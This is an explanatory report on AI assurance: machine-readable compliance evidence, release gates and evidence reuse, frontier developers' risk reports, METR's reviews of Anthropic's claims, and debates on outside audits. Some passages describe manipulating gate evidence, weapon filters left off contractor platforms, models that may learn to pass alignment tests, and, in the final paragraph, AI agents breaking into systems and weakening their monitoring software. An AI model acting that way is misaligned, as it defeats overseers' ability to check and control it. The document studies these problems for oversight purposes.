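A gate is stronger than a dashboard because a release can go ahead while a dashboard shows red. A failed gate blocks the release unless someone overrides it, and the override is recorded under that person's name.

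The same checks also need to run on a schedule, because a gate that runs only when the retailer changes something would miss a supplier's unannounced update. *AI Assurance* (2026) also stresses this risk.

Some deployment gates check only the format of a rule. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes machine-readable rule files for AI agents, with a validator that rejects a deployment if its file doesn't follow the required format. The validator would catch a refund rule that has no limit, but it would miss a limit set per payment that should have been set per complaint.

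### A shared format for the evidence

A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants may have to document the same bias check under several laws and standards, each with its own terms. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing such checks in the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a format NIST developed for cybersecurity. OSCAL has separate file types, including ones for lists of controls, test plans, test results and repairs, and one file can refer to several laws.

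OSCAL has no AI-specific fields, so the paper adds 16 properties. Five describe what to measure, including the metric, the threshold and how serious a failure would be. Four cover when and how the check runs, and whether a failure leads to a log entry, a warning or a block. Four link the check to a risk, its treatment, a policy and an objective. The last three record the reason for the threshold, the criteria for accepting the remaining risk, and any consultation with the people affected. These three are the most useful to a reviewer, because a threshold without a reason is hard to challenge. Software can confirm that they are filled in, but not whether the reason is good.

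While the model trains or runs, seven probes record the code's structure, hashes of the data and model, the installed software packages, the computing environment, the hardware used, carbon emissions, and whether anyone ran the policy check during the session. The last probe is particularly valuable because without it a team could skip the check and still produce an impressive folder of evidence.

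Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested the software on two systems. One was a simple credit-scoring model based on a public dataset of 1,000 German loans. In this test, the disparity ratio is the rate of good outcomes in the worst-off group divided by the rate in the best-off group, so 1 means equal treatment.

| When | Check | Result | Required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Bad loans per good loan in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
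| Before training | Gender disparity | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Age disparity | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Difference between the genders in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The software recorded the age failure as a risk and opened a repair item for it. According to the paper, a rule set to "block" would have halted training. The researchers then gave some loans more weight to reduce the gender difference, and trained the model. The age disparity remained because the reweighting addressed only gender. The test therefore shows that the software can detect and record a failure, but it is weaker evidence that the gate stops training.

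The other system uses a published model, as a hospital might, to mark 105 anatomical structures in whole-body CT scans. The software produced 37 results, broken down by patients' age and gender, but the paper doesn't report their values. The test shows that the same tools can be attached to a very different system without changes to its code, but it doesn't show anything about the quality of the scans.

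Both tests concern evidence from before a system goes on sale. The study didn't cover monitoring after release, so it can't show whether the format would help with a fault like the September fraud. Cilla Ugarte is also the founder of Venturalitica, the company that develops the software. The code and data are public, so outsiders can check the results.

### A gender check that may not measure gender

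The table in the paper lists gender disparity as a pass at 0.818, but the text gives a "positive rate" of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men. The ratio of those rates is 0.787, which would fail the 0.80 rule, so this result needs checking.

"Positive" here probably means a bad loan. The dataset has 300 bad loans and 700 good ones, which gives the 0.429 in the table. The overall rate must lie between the rates for women and men, and only the share of bad loans, 30 per cent, lies between 27.68 and 35.16. If the text gives the rates of bad loans, the rates of good loans are 64.84 per cent for women and 72.32 per cent for men. Their ratio is 0.897, which passes easily.

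The figure of 0.897 doesn't match 0.818 either. Venturalitica's *Level 1*, a tutorial that runs the same test, takes gender from a column called "Personal status and sex", which has four categories, as Hugging Face's *german credit* shows. Under the dataset's original labels, 30 of the 50 divorced or separated men (60.0 per cent) and 402 of the 548 single men (73.4 per cent) had good loans, which gives a ratio of 0.818. The published pass therefore seems to compare two groups of men. The rate for women falls between those two rates, so it doesn't affect the result.

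*South German Credit*, a corrected version of the data in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, reports errors in the original coding information. In the corrected coding, single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from this column or use it to measure gender disparity.

The age failure may also mean less than it seems. The tutorial says it checks a disparity ratio for "raw age", which suggests that it treats every year of age as a separate group. With 1,000 borrowers aged 19 to 75, most groups are small. Suppose there were 50 groups of 20 people, and everyone had the same 70 per cent chance of a good loan. By luck alone, the worst group would typically have about 47 per cent good loans and the best about 93 per cent, giving a ratio of about 0.5, which is the threshold.

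Even if every hash in this test is correct and every file matches the OSCAL format, someone who knows the data still has to check which groups the program compared. The software could make that easier by printing each group's name and size beside the ratio.

Missing checks are another weakness. According to Venturalitica's *API Reference*, the software skips any check it can't calculate unless it runs in strict mode, which switches on automatically in standard release pipelines. An analyst who runs it on a laptop could therefore get a report with no failures because the software skipped the checks it couldn't calculate. The software also accepts values calculated elsewhere, so a record may contain a number that no probe measured. A pack should give the number of rules beside the number of results and mark any value calculated elsewhere.

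The software can also have a language model draft the technical documentation that EU law requires. In Venturalitica's *60-Second Quickstart*, the sample draft gives age disparity as 0.36, although the run on the same page gives 0.286. A safer design would be to have a program copy the figures and the language model write only the text around them.

### When an old result still counts

If the retailer changes only the agent's greeting, it probably doesn't want to repeat all 3,000 test conversations. Reusing old results saves money, but some of them may be stale. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* defines when a record is still valid for a new version. All six conditions must hold:

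1. The signature belongs to someone, or some program, with authority to sign for that check.
2. The rule for the check is the same as when the record was made.
3. The record concerns the same use, setting and level of risk.
4. Every input on the check's list is identical in the new version.
5. The record has not expired.
6. The result was a pass.

In this design, a planner decides which checks to repeat, and a gate independently determines which records the new version needs. If the planner makes a mistake, the gate can still hold the release, and the worst result is wasted work or a delay.

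The researchers compared this gate with two simpler ones. The first releases a version if every check the planner scheduled has passed. The second requires a signed pass for each compulsory check and the current policy, but doesn't examine who signed or which version the record describes.

| Fault or manipulation | Scheduled checks only | Signatures only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a necessary check | Released | Released | Held |
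| Evidence comes from another deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone edits a failed result into a pass | Released | Held | Held |
| The model team signs its own result | Released | Released | Held |
| The evidence has expired | Held | Released | Held |
| The policy changes before release | Released | Held | Held |
| A team submits a high-risk system as low-risk | Released | Released | Held |
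| Nobody ran a compulsory check | Released | Held | Held |
| An input missing from the list changes | Released | Released | Released |
| Total held, out of nine | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The full gate's score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same researchers designed the gate and chose the manipulations used to test it. They also assumed that nobody steals a signing key and that authorised signers report what they measured. The simpler gates' low scores are more informative. People often rely on "all tests green" and "all records signed" for confidence, but these checks missed most of the faults here.

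The fault that passed every gate is the most important one. In that scenario, someone changed how a fairness check divided people into groups, but the definition of the groups wasn't on the check's list of inputs. The gates compare only what is on the list, and all of that still matched, so the old result counted as valid.

### How often the list is wrong

To find out how common this fault is, *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* replayed the history of 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that repeats a step in an AI pipeline only if an input on the step's list has changed. For each of the 38,083 commits (saved changes) in these histories, the researchers worked out which steps DVC would repeat, then analysed the code to find inputs missing from the lists.

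| What triggers a repeat | Step runs avoided | Commits with a stale result | Same, also counting changes to software packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to a listed input | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, or a change to imported code | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, or a change to software packages | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Listed inputs, with a full repeat after any unlisted change | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

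Imported code is code that a step uses from other files. A program can find most of it automatically, and adding it to the lists removed most of the stale results with little added work. Changes to software packages are harder to judge, since an update may affect every step or none.

The 3.3 per cent is about one commit in 30. Stale results were concentrated in 31 per cent of the projects, and more than half of the projects had none. They were most common in steps that evaluate a model, whose results an evidence pack would rely on. Of the reused results from these steps, 4.9 per cent were stale, compared with 2.0 per cent for steps that prepare data.

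The fall to 0.4 per cent is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used imported code both to decide which results were stale and to fix the problem. Both steps would miss an input that their analysis can't detect, such as a file whose name the program computes as it runs. Listing imported code is still clearly worthwhile, but the true remaining share is probably higher than 0.4 per cent.

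A manual audit of 40 randomly chosen cases gives a better idea of how much the stale results matter. The researchers found a real missing input in 36 of them. In 14 cases (35 per cent), the change had plausibly altered the result, for example because someone had rewritten the instructions of the agents under test. In another 22 the change was harmless, and the remaining four were errors in the analysis. If 35 per cent of all flagged commits are serious, then about 1.2 per cent of all commits reused a result that was probably wrong. With only 40 cases, the true share of serious cases could be anywhere from 22 to 50 per cent.

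The researchers also tried to run 40 flagged steps before and after the change. Only three gave a usable comparison. The output changed in one, where someone had added 13 features to a settings file for a model that predicts which customers will leave. It stayed the same in the other two. A fourth step ran before the change but not after it, and four more gave different outputs in two runs of the same version. The remaining 32 failed for reasons such as missing files or packages. Three comparisons are too few to confirm the audit, but the failures suggest that reproducing a result from a pack may be difficult. The retailer could ask an engineer from another team to repeat one test using only the pack's contents.

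Many of the projects were coursework or personal experiments, and a commit isn't a release. Companies may keep better lists or worse ones.

### Property values in Cook County

In one of the projects, the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois publishes the code for a model that produces initial assessed values for homes. On 24 January 2024, a commit changed one line in the script that evaluates the model. The old line capped estimated values at 1 before the script calculated several measures of fairness, including whether cheap and expensive homes received equally accurate assessments. The new line raised any value below 1 to 1, which was evidently the original intention.

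The script wasn't listed as an input to the evaluation step. The instructions in the project's documentation were to run a DVC command that repeats a step only if necessary, so the command would have kept the old fairness statistics after the correction. A gate that compared only the listed inputs would have accepted those statistics.

In August 2024 the office added the scripts to the lists. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* found stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before that change, including 50 from the evaluation step, and in none of the 141 commits after it. This supports the study's analysis, because the project's maintainers had chosen the same repair. But the replay shows what the tool would have done, and staff may have forced a full repeat at important moments. The study doesn't report that any homeowner received a wrong valuation.

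### Spot checks on reused results

Because no list is certain to be complete, the study suggests repeating a random sample of the reused checks and comparing the results. Let ρ be the share of reused checks that the team repeats at each release, and n the number of releases in which a missing input has changed. The chance that the fault escapes every time is:

(1 − ρ)ⁿ

If the team repeats a random 10 per cent of its checks at each release and a fault in one check affects 20 releases, the chance that the faulty check is never repeated is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. That chance falls below 5 per cent after 29 releases, which would take about seven months for a team that changes its agent's instructions every week. The method also finds faults late, because the faulty check is first repeated, on average, in the tenth affected release.

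The formula holds only if the team draws a new random sample at each release, independently of earlier ones, and if repeating the faulty check always reveals the fault. A team that repeats the same 10 per cent of checks at every release will never find a fault in the rest. If a repeat reveals the fault only 35 per cent of the time, the chance of detection at each release falls from 10 to 3.5 per cent. The probability that the fault goes undetected through all 20 releases is then 0.965²⁰, or about 49 per cent.

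Two runs of the same test on a language model can differ by chance, so the team has to decide how large a difference to treat as real, and it may miss a small fault that falls below that limit. Rerunning a tenth of the checks at each release, in rotation, would at least give every check a fresh run within ten releases.

In the replay, spot checks that repeated 10 per cent of the reused steps, with each missing input added to the list as it was found, cut commits with stale results by at most 22 per cent. Listing all imported code after the first missing input was found cut them by up to 55 per cent, and listing it all from the start cut them by 87 per cent. Spot checks are therefore better for detecting that the list is incomplete than for completing it.

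### Legal duties as executable checks

Other prototypes start from the law. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 43 checks that run before, during and after release. The Act is often vague. It requires "appropriate levels" of robustness, for example, without giving a number. The paper sets the pass mark as follows:

pass mark = the higher of (industry floor) and (provider's documented result − tolerated drop)

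Suppose a provider documents that its chatbot resists 95 per cent of attacks and tolerates a drop of three percentage points. With a floor of 90 per cent, the pass mark is 92 per cent. If the provider had documented only 80 per cent, the pass mark would be the floor, 90 per cent. The formula stops a provider from lowering the standard by making modest claims, provided that the floor is sensible. The software stores all three numbers with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them.

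Paul and Nandy compared the automated checks with a manual audit of a chatbot that answers 12,000 questions a day in a regulated field. The checks found all eight problems that the auditors had found. One problem was that the team rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the risks, because the model itself hadn't changed. After three rebuilds, the share of answers with invented content had risen from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. The automated audit took 18 hours, compared with 72 for the manual one, and people spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures that the software flagged.

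On a second system, which writes marketing text, the checks matched all four of the auditors' findings. The results are encouraging but come from only two systems. The paper doesn't say whether the people who wrote the checks already knew what the auditors had found, which would have made a match easier. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that either found everything.

One of the eight findings depends heavily on the choice of measure. The software flagged the team's 50 reviewed answers a day as far too few to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence. That requirement can reasonably be read in two ways. One is that the team should see at least one bad answer when 5 per cent are bad, which takes 59 reviews, so 50 is nearly adequate. The other is that the team should estimate the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, which may take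 about 380 reviews.

Sharma and Kunkel (2026) state in *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* that their method does not automate legal interpretation. A person writes and approves each duty in a structured form, and a program converts it into a check. They ran the checks 24 times on records they had made by hand for an AI system that allocates computing time. One record, which lacked an explanation of the decision, failed under their EU rules but passed under their US and Chinese rules. A verdict of "compliant" therefore means little unless the evidence pack names the rules used.

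In *Audit-as-code*, Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) describe a gate that passes a system, warns about it or blocks it. Of 1,000 synthetic scenarios, 409 passed. Missing evidence was the most common cause of failure, with 267 cases. The researchers also tried a gate that checked only whether the required documents were present. They report that it let through 41 per cent of the cases with a safety fault, such as leaked personal data, which suggests that a checklist that only counts files is not enough.

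The full gate's perfect score in the same comparison isn't evidence of its accuracy, because the researchers used its own verdicts as the correct answers. Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. A scenario can pass the full gate only if all its documents are present, so a gate that checks only for documents should pass every scenario the full gate passes. Muhammad and colleagues report that the document-only gate passed just 89 per cent of them. The two gates may have used different lists of documents, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

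### Checks after release

Continuous assurance continues the checks after deployment, so that new evidence can change an earlier decision. Xiaofei Zhao illustrates this with an invented chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. A monitoring program checks a sample of 1,000 live answers for factual errors. If the error rate reaches 3 per cent, an engineer is alerted, and if it exceeds 4 per cent, the software restores the previous version. In the example, the rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent after several weeks, and the software restores the previous version.

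The main advantage is speed, since nobody has to wait for a quarterly report. But the example also shows how an automatic response can miss the cause of a problem. The error rate probably rose because users had begun to ask about subjects that the documents didn't cover. The older version would face the same questions and might do no better. Also, 50 errors in 1,000 answers are compatible with a true rate of about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent, so the true rate may be below the threshold for restoring the old version. For the refund agent, automatically switching refunds off would be safer than restoring an older agent that might have the same weakness.

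The design also combines evidence by formula. If 8,000 documents are 95 per cent accurate and someone adds 2,000 that are 80 per cent accurate, the software records the new collection as 92 per cent accurate without a new test. That figure is correct for the collection as a whole, but if most users ask about subjects covered in the new documents, the answers they receive could be much closer to 80 per cent accurate.

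Expert attention is more likely than computing time to limit continuous assurance. A prototype in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) updated its verdict within 1.1 milliseconds of a policy change. But *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published studies, describes a programme covering medical imaging AI at several healthcare facilities that combines automatic monitoring with expert review and follow-up investigation. Xiaofei Zhao likewise proposes that some gates require a signed statement from an expert on questions that can't be answered with a number, such as ethical ones.

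### What people still have to judge

Automation is good at checking where a record came from, whether it is fresh and whether the pack is complete, but each check has a limit. A signature establishes origin only while the signing key is safe. The freshness check covers only the inputs listed for the record, and the completeness check covers only what the written rules require.

People have to decide whether the lists and the measures are right. If the retailer turned its original £200 rule into code, the probe, the record and the gate could all work correctly and split refunds would still get through. Someone who handles complaints might see the flaw at once, but only if the retailer shows them the rule in plain language.

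The people who review a rule should include someone who understands the harm and someone who knows what the data mean. They should review the rule again after every severe incident, and whenever a check has passed for so long that nobody remembers what it measures.

The retailer can also test the gate by planting a fault. An engineer prepares a copy of the agent that splits large refunds and submits it as an ordinary release, with the final step disabled so that the copy can't reach customers. If the gate lets it through, a rule is missing or a measure is wrong. Internal audit should choose the fault, because the people who wrote the rules tend to think of faults that the rules already cover.

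## What AI developers' published risk reports show

Published company documents describe systems that people already use, so they are closer to real practice than tests of prototypes. They show which claims a developer will make in public and what it offers in support, and occasionally a later document corrects an earlier one. This evidence is observational, though. Developers weren't randomly assigned to publish, so the documents can't show that publishing makes a model safer.

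### What companies publish and who approves it

When developers release a major model, they most often publish a system card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines whether an outsider can trace how test results led to the decision to release in eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o summarized its tests in a scorecard, which rated the overall risk "medium" because the highest-rated category, persuasion, was medium. OpenAI was more careful in its later card for o1, warning that the tests set only a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting might reveal more ability, and that the final model could differ slightly from the one tested. Google DeepMind divided its account of Gemini 3 Pro between a short model card, a longer safety report and a supplement on methods. According to the card, the model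 reached none of the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, but only the longer report defines those thresholds.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A safety committee of the board can demand reports. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies.

Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all public models, and any internal ones that pose much greater risks than earlier reports described. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, then approve it and decide what to do about the models.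 Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a separate body that controls the board, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The board and the trust have to approve a report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

| Reader | What the policy promises them |
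|---|---|
| Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The full report, the internal feedback and any outside feedback, before they decide |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The decision, the report and the internal feedback, after approval |
| At least 200 employees | The full report |
| Other staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal redactions |
| An outside reviewer, if there is one | Every section, with only the redactions that Anthropic's legal position requires |
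| The public | A redacted version that discloses each redaction |

A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so if two reports are published six months apart, an event just after the first one's cut-off date could take seven months to reach the public. A separate rule gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model is much riskier than those it has already analysed. That rule doesn't cover a failed safeguard on an existing model.

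Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so significant that a reader of the public version couldn't judge the conclusions. In other cases the trust may ask for a review. Anthropic (2026) dates this power to 29 April in its list of policy changes. The company also promises that a third party will check roughly once a year whether it followed its own procedures, but this check doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right.

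Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This change makes a risk report harder to check, because readers could once compare a model with a fixed requirement but now have to judge whether the company's case for continuing is persuasive.

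### Could Claude Opus 4.6 replace a researcher?

Anthropic published the first of these reports in February 2026. In it, the company claimed, among other things, that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes this claim unusually easy to trace.

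Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research because it couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, so it concluded that the risk was very low in all fields.

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between its models, so the premise depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Five people did not choose it at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result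 was that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one answer was missing.

METR's main objection is that "below 50 per cent" covers everything from 0 to 49. The survey would have produced the same result if all 15 people had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, which is not a very low risk. Following up only the worrying answers could also push the total in one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it was shown. The sample is also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random, the five who initially gave a higher answer would be compatible with anything from 11 to 59 per cent of its researchers doing so.

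METR also disputes the later steps. It argues that a model that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating AI research. It also says Anthropic gave no explicit reason to think AI research would become dangerous before other areas, such as weapons research.

Anthropic did not ask METR to assess any redactions in this part of the report. But the report never included the survey questions, the internal test suites or the detailed results of monitoring for faster progress. Anthropic's rule on compulsory review is based on what redactions remove, so leaving evidence out of the first draft would not trigger it.

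Readers of the public text could not have checked the claim. The system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed the five initial answers and the follow-up, but METR learned about the missing answer only through private correspondence. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. Anthropic's conclusion therefore seems right, although its survey couldn't support it.

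The decision was whether Opus 4.6 was safe enough to keep in use, and it stayed on public release throughout. METR didn't recommend withdrawing the model, but expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey. For the next survey, it advised a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "below 1 per cent". Two days after METR delivered its final text, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews, though the dates don't show that one led to the other.

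The review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May, although Anthropic's policy is for reviewers to comment within 30 days. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which neither the claim nor the review applied. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't. METR was free throughout to disclose that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto and let companies remove only sensitive details.

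### The August report and its correction

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the situation as of 15 July, raised the company's rating for the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it doesn't plan to release, but that it isn't slowing development broadly.

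The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a less prominent revision, in which Anthropic raised its February verdict on the risk from chemical and biological weapons, also from "very low" to "low". For 11 months, the filters meant to block help with such weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. The same setting had also switched off logging. The February report was wrong because Anthropic hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk, and readers could not have spotted the omission.

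Anthropic then used another of its models to search the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and people deliberately testing the safeguards had produced 378. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the testers, and found no clear misuse. If the 30 came from the 378, that result is still compatible with about 35 cases of misuse among the 378. This matters because Anthropic concedes that someone seeking weapons could probably have got a job as a tester. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but adds that finding it makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

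Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, and The Next Web notes that no rival has disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may still have had similar gaps. A developer that looks harder for gaps and publishes more of what it finds will have a worse public record than one that does less, at least for a time.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons between the two reports. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since May it has covered models that can take the place of scarce human experts. In August Anthropic reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new definition. Anthropic says the new wording fits the threat better, and it may, but under the old wording the company might have had to declare that it had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026),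 a commentator who welcomes the reports and praises their openness, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should need much stronger reasons than they do now to change such rules.

Mowshowitz also finds several central claims hard to evaluate from outside. One is that Anthropic's experience with deliberately adversarial training makes widespread hidden misalignment "somewhat unlikely". To judge this, an outsider would need to know what the company tried, how often its methods caught the problem, and how closely the experiments resembled normal training. The trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the report came out.

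Anthropic included a review by one of the models under assessment. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The review found the section on misalignment largely faithful but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. It also criticised the complete redaction of an incident that it judged among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The review took only 24 minutes, and a model that might be misaligned is a poor judge of its own alignment. The criticisms are still worth following up, because the model had access to the internal record and a human reviewer could check each of them against the same documents.

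### What executives heard

Claude's review also disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating had been "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides. Outsiders rarely learn this much about such decisions. Under its policy, Anthropic sends the internal feedback to the board and the trust but doesn't commit to publishing it. A reader of the public report can't tell whether directors saw the strongest objection, whether anyone asked about the contractors' platforms, or whether a dissenting expert was heard.

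A company's candour in public is therefore weak evidence of how candid its internal reporting is. Directors might receive a much franker account than the public does, or they might get the same 186 pages and read only the summary. To find out, someone would have to compare the board's papers and minutes with the evidence staff had at the time. Anthropic has promised to tell its board every quarter about reports that staff may have broken the policy, which is useful, but the public cannot see what the board is told.

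### Whether companies act on outside findings

In November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues published a broader study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards in developers' own frameworks.

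The researchers then looked for a public response from companies to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company had documented and explicitly linked to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

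The study establishes that companies publicly answered at least 25 of the 179 findings, or 14 per cent. They may have acted on some of the other 154 (86 per cent), because the study would count a developer as not responding if it fixed a fault quietly or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. If companies had silently fixed half of those 154, they would have acted on 57 per cent of all the findings. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer to the truth, which is a problem for a customer who wants to know whether a published fault still exists.

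Companies could narrow the range with little effort by numbering each outside finding and listing in the next system card what they did about it, including any decision to do nothing. The Belfer Center's study goes further, recommending formal mechanisms for access, remedies and follow-up, modelled on oversight in sectors such as food, drugs and transport.

### The 2023 commitments

In an older study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their eight promises to the Biden administration. The researchers divided the promises into 30 indicators, each worded as in the original text, and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The scores therefore depended on what each company had published. The average was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent,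 and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

The companies scored worst on their promise to secure model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The 16 companies averaged 17 per cent across three indicators, which covered cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. Eleven of them, including Meta and NVIDIA, scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public proof. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and publishing some details would help thieves. Several of the companies hardly develop models. The score is therefore better evidence of a badly designed pledge than of weak security. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as proof, and suggest that companies report their progress after six months.

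The figures are out of date because the researchers stopped collecting documents at the end of 2024. Since then, California has begun to require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic's February 2026 report has an appendix that lists notable controls for securing model weights, and Anthropic also maintains a public account of how it meets its voluntary commitments. Such documents would give a scorer today more to work with. But the list of controls is the company's own description of its defences, and another appendix, titled only "[Appendix redacted]", is withheld from the public report.

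### Open evidence or confidential audits

Giving auditors more access may not be the remedy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing is more advanced than the science behind it. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, is concerned with the risk that humanity loses control of AI.

An auditor needs a precise claim and an agreed way to test it. Cotra sees neither for loss of control. Companies' claims are too general to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Scientists have no settled method for measuring whether a capable model would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only show that the model learned during training to do well on those tests. The risk is also hard to bound even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly accelerate its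 own development.

If an auditor approves a claim under these conditions, the public gets two judgements it can't check instead of one. A favourable audit could then do harm by making an open scientific question look settled. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work. Independent scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from rapid development, could help set the standards. Readers could also see whether an evaluator had investigated thoroughly or gone easy on the developer.

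In the Opus 4.6 survey, "very low" had no number attached, and staff had no way to express a very low probability. METR's itemised objections were more useful than a verdict of "pass" would have been, because a reader can examine each one and disagree with it.

But the same review also supports giving evaluators confidential access. METR discovered the missing answer because Anthropic shared unpublished material. Some evidence can't safely be made public, such as the exact ways people get past a weapons filter, and companies also have trade secrets and personal data to protect. If evaluators could see only what they can publish, the most sensitive weaknesses would stay hidden from everyone outside the company.

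Some audits don't have to wait for the science of misalignment to advance, such as checking whether a filter ran on all of a company's traffic, which has a yes or no answer. An auditor could have found the contractor gap by comparing the list of platforms with the filter's records, without any theory of misalignment. Cotra's objection is strong for claims about what a model would do if it could escape control, but much weaker for claims about whether a safeguard was switched on.

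The two approaches are compatible if investigators get confidential access and then publish the evidence behind their conclusions. In an early example, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also shared an unredacted report for the sabotage review of Opus 4.6 that METR (2026) published in March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the approach to a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they can examine the published reasoning.

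Cotra accepts that transparency will never be complete. In an investigation of an incident at OpenAI, METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. The disagreement remains serious when the decisive evidence has to stay secret, as it might for a claim that no foreign government could steal a model's weights. The public then has to rely on the reviewer's judgement, so the choice of reviewer is very important. Anthropic's policy requires the trust to approve reviewers and bars anyone with a financial interest in the company. Two teams working separately would be better still, since a disagreement between them would show the public that the evidence was open to dispute.

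## AI incidents that tested evidence and reporting

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without permission, and some weakened the software that monitored them. Emails, timelines and company statements about these incidents show who knew what and when, which published risk reports rarely do.

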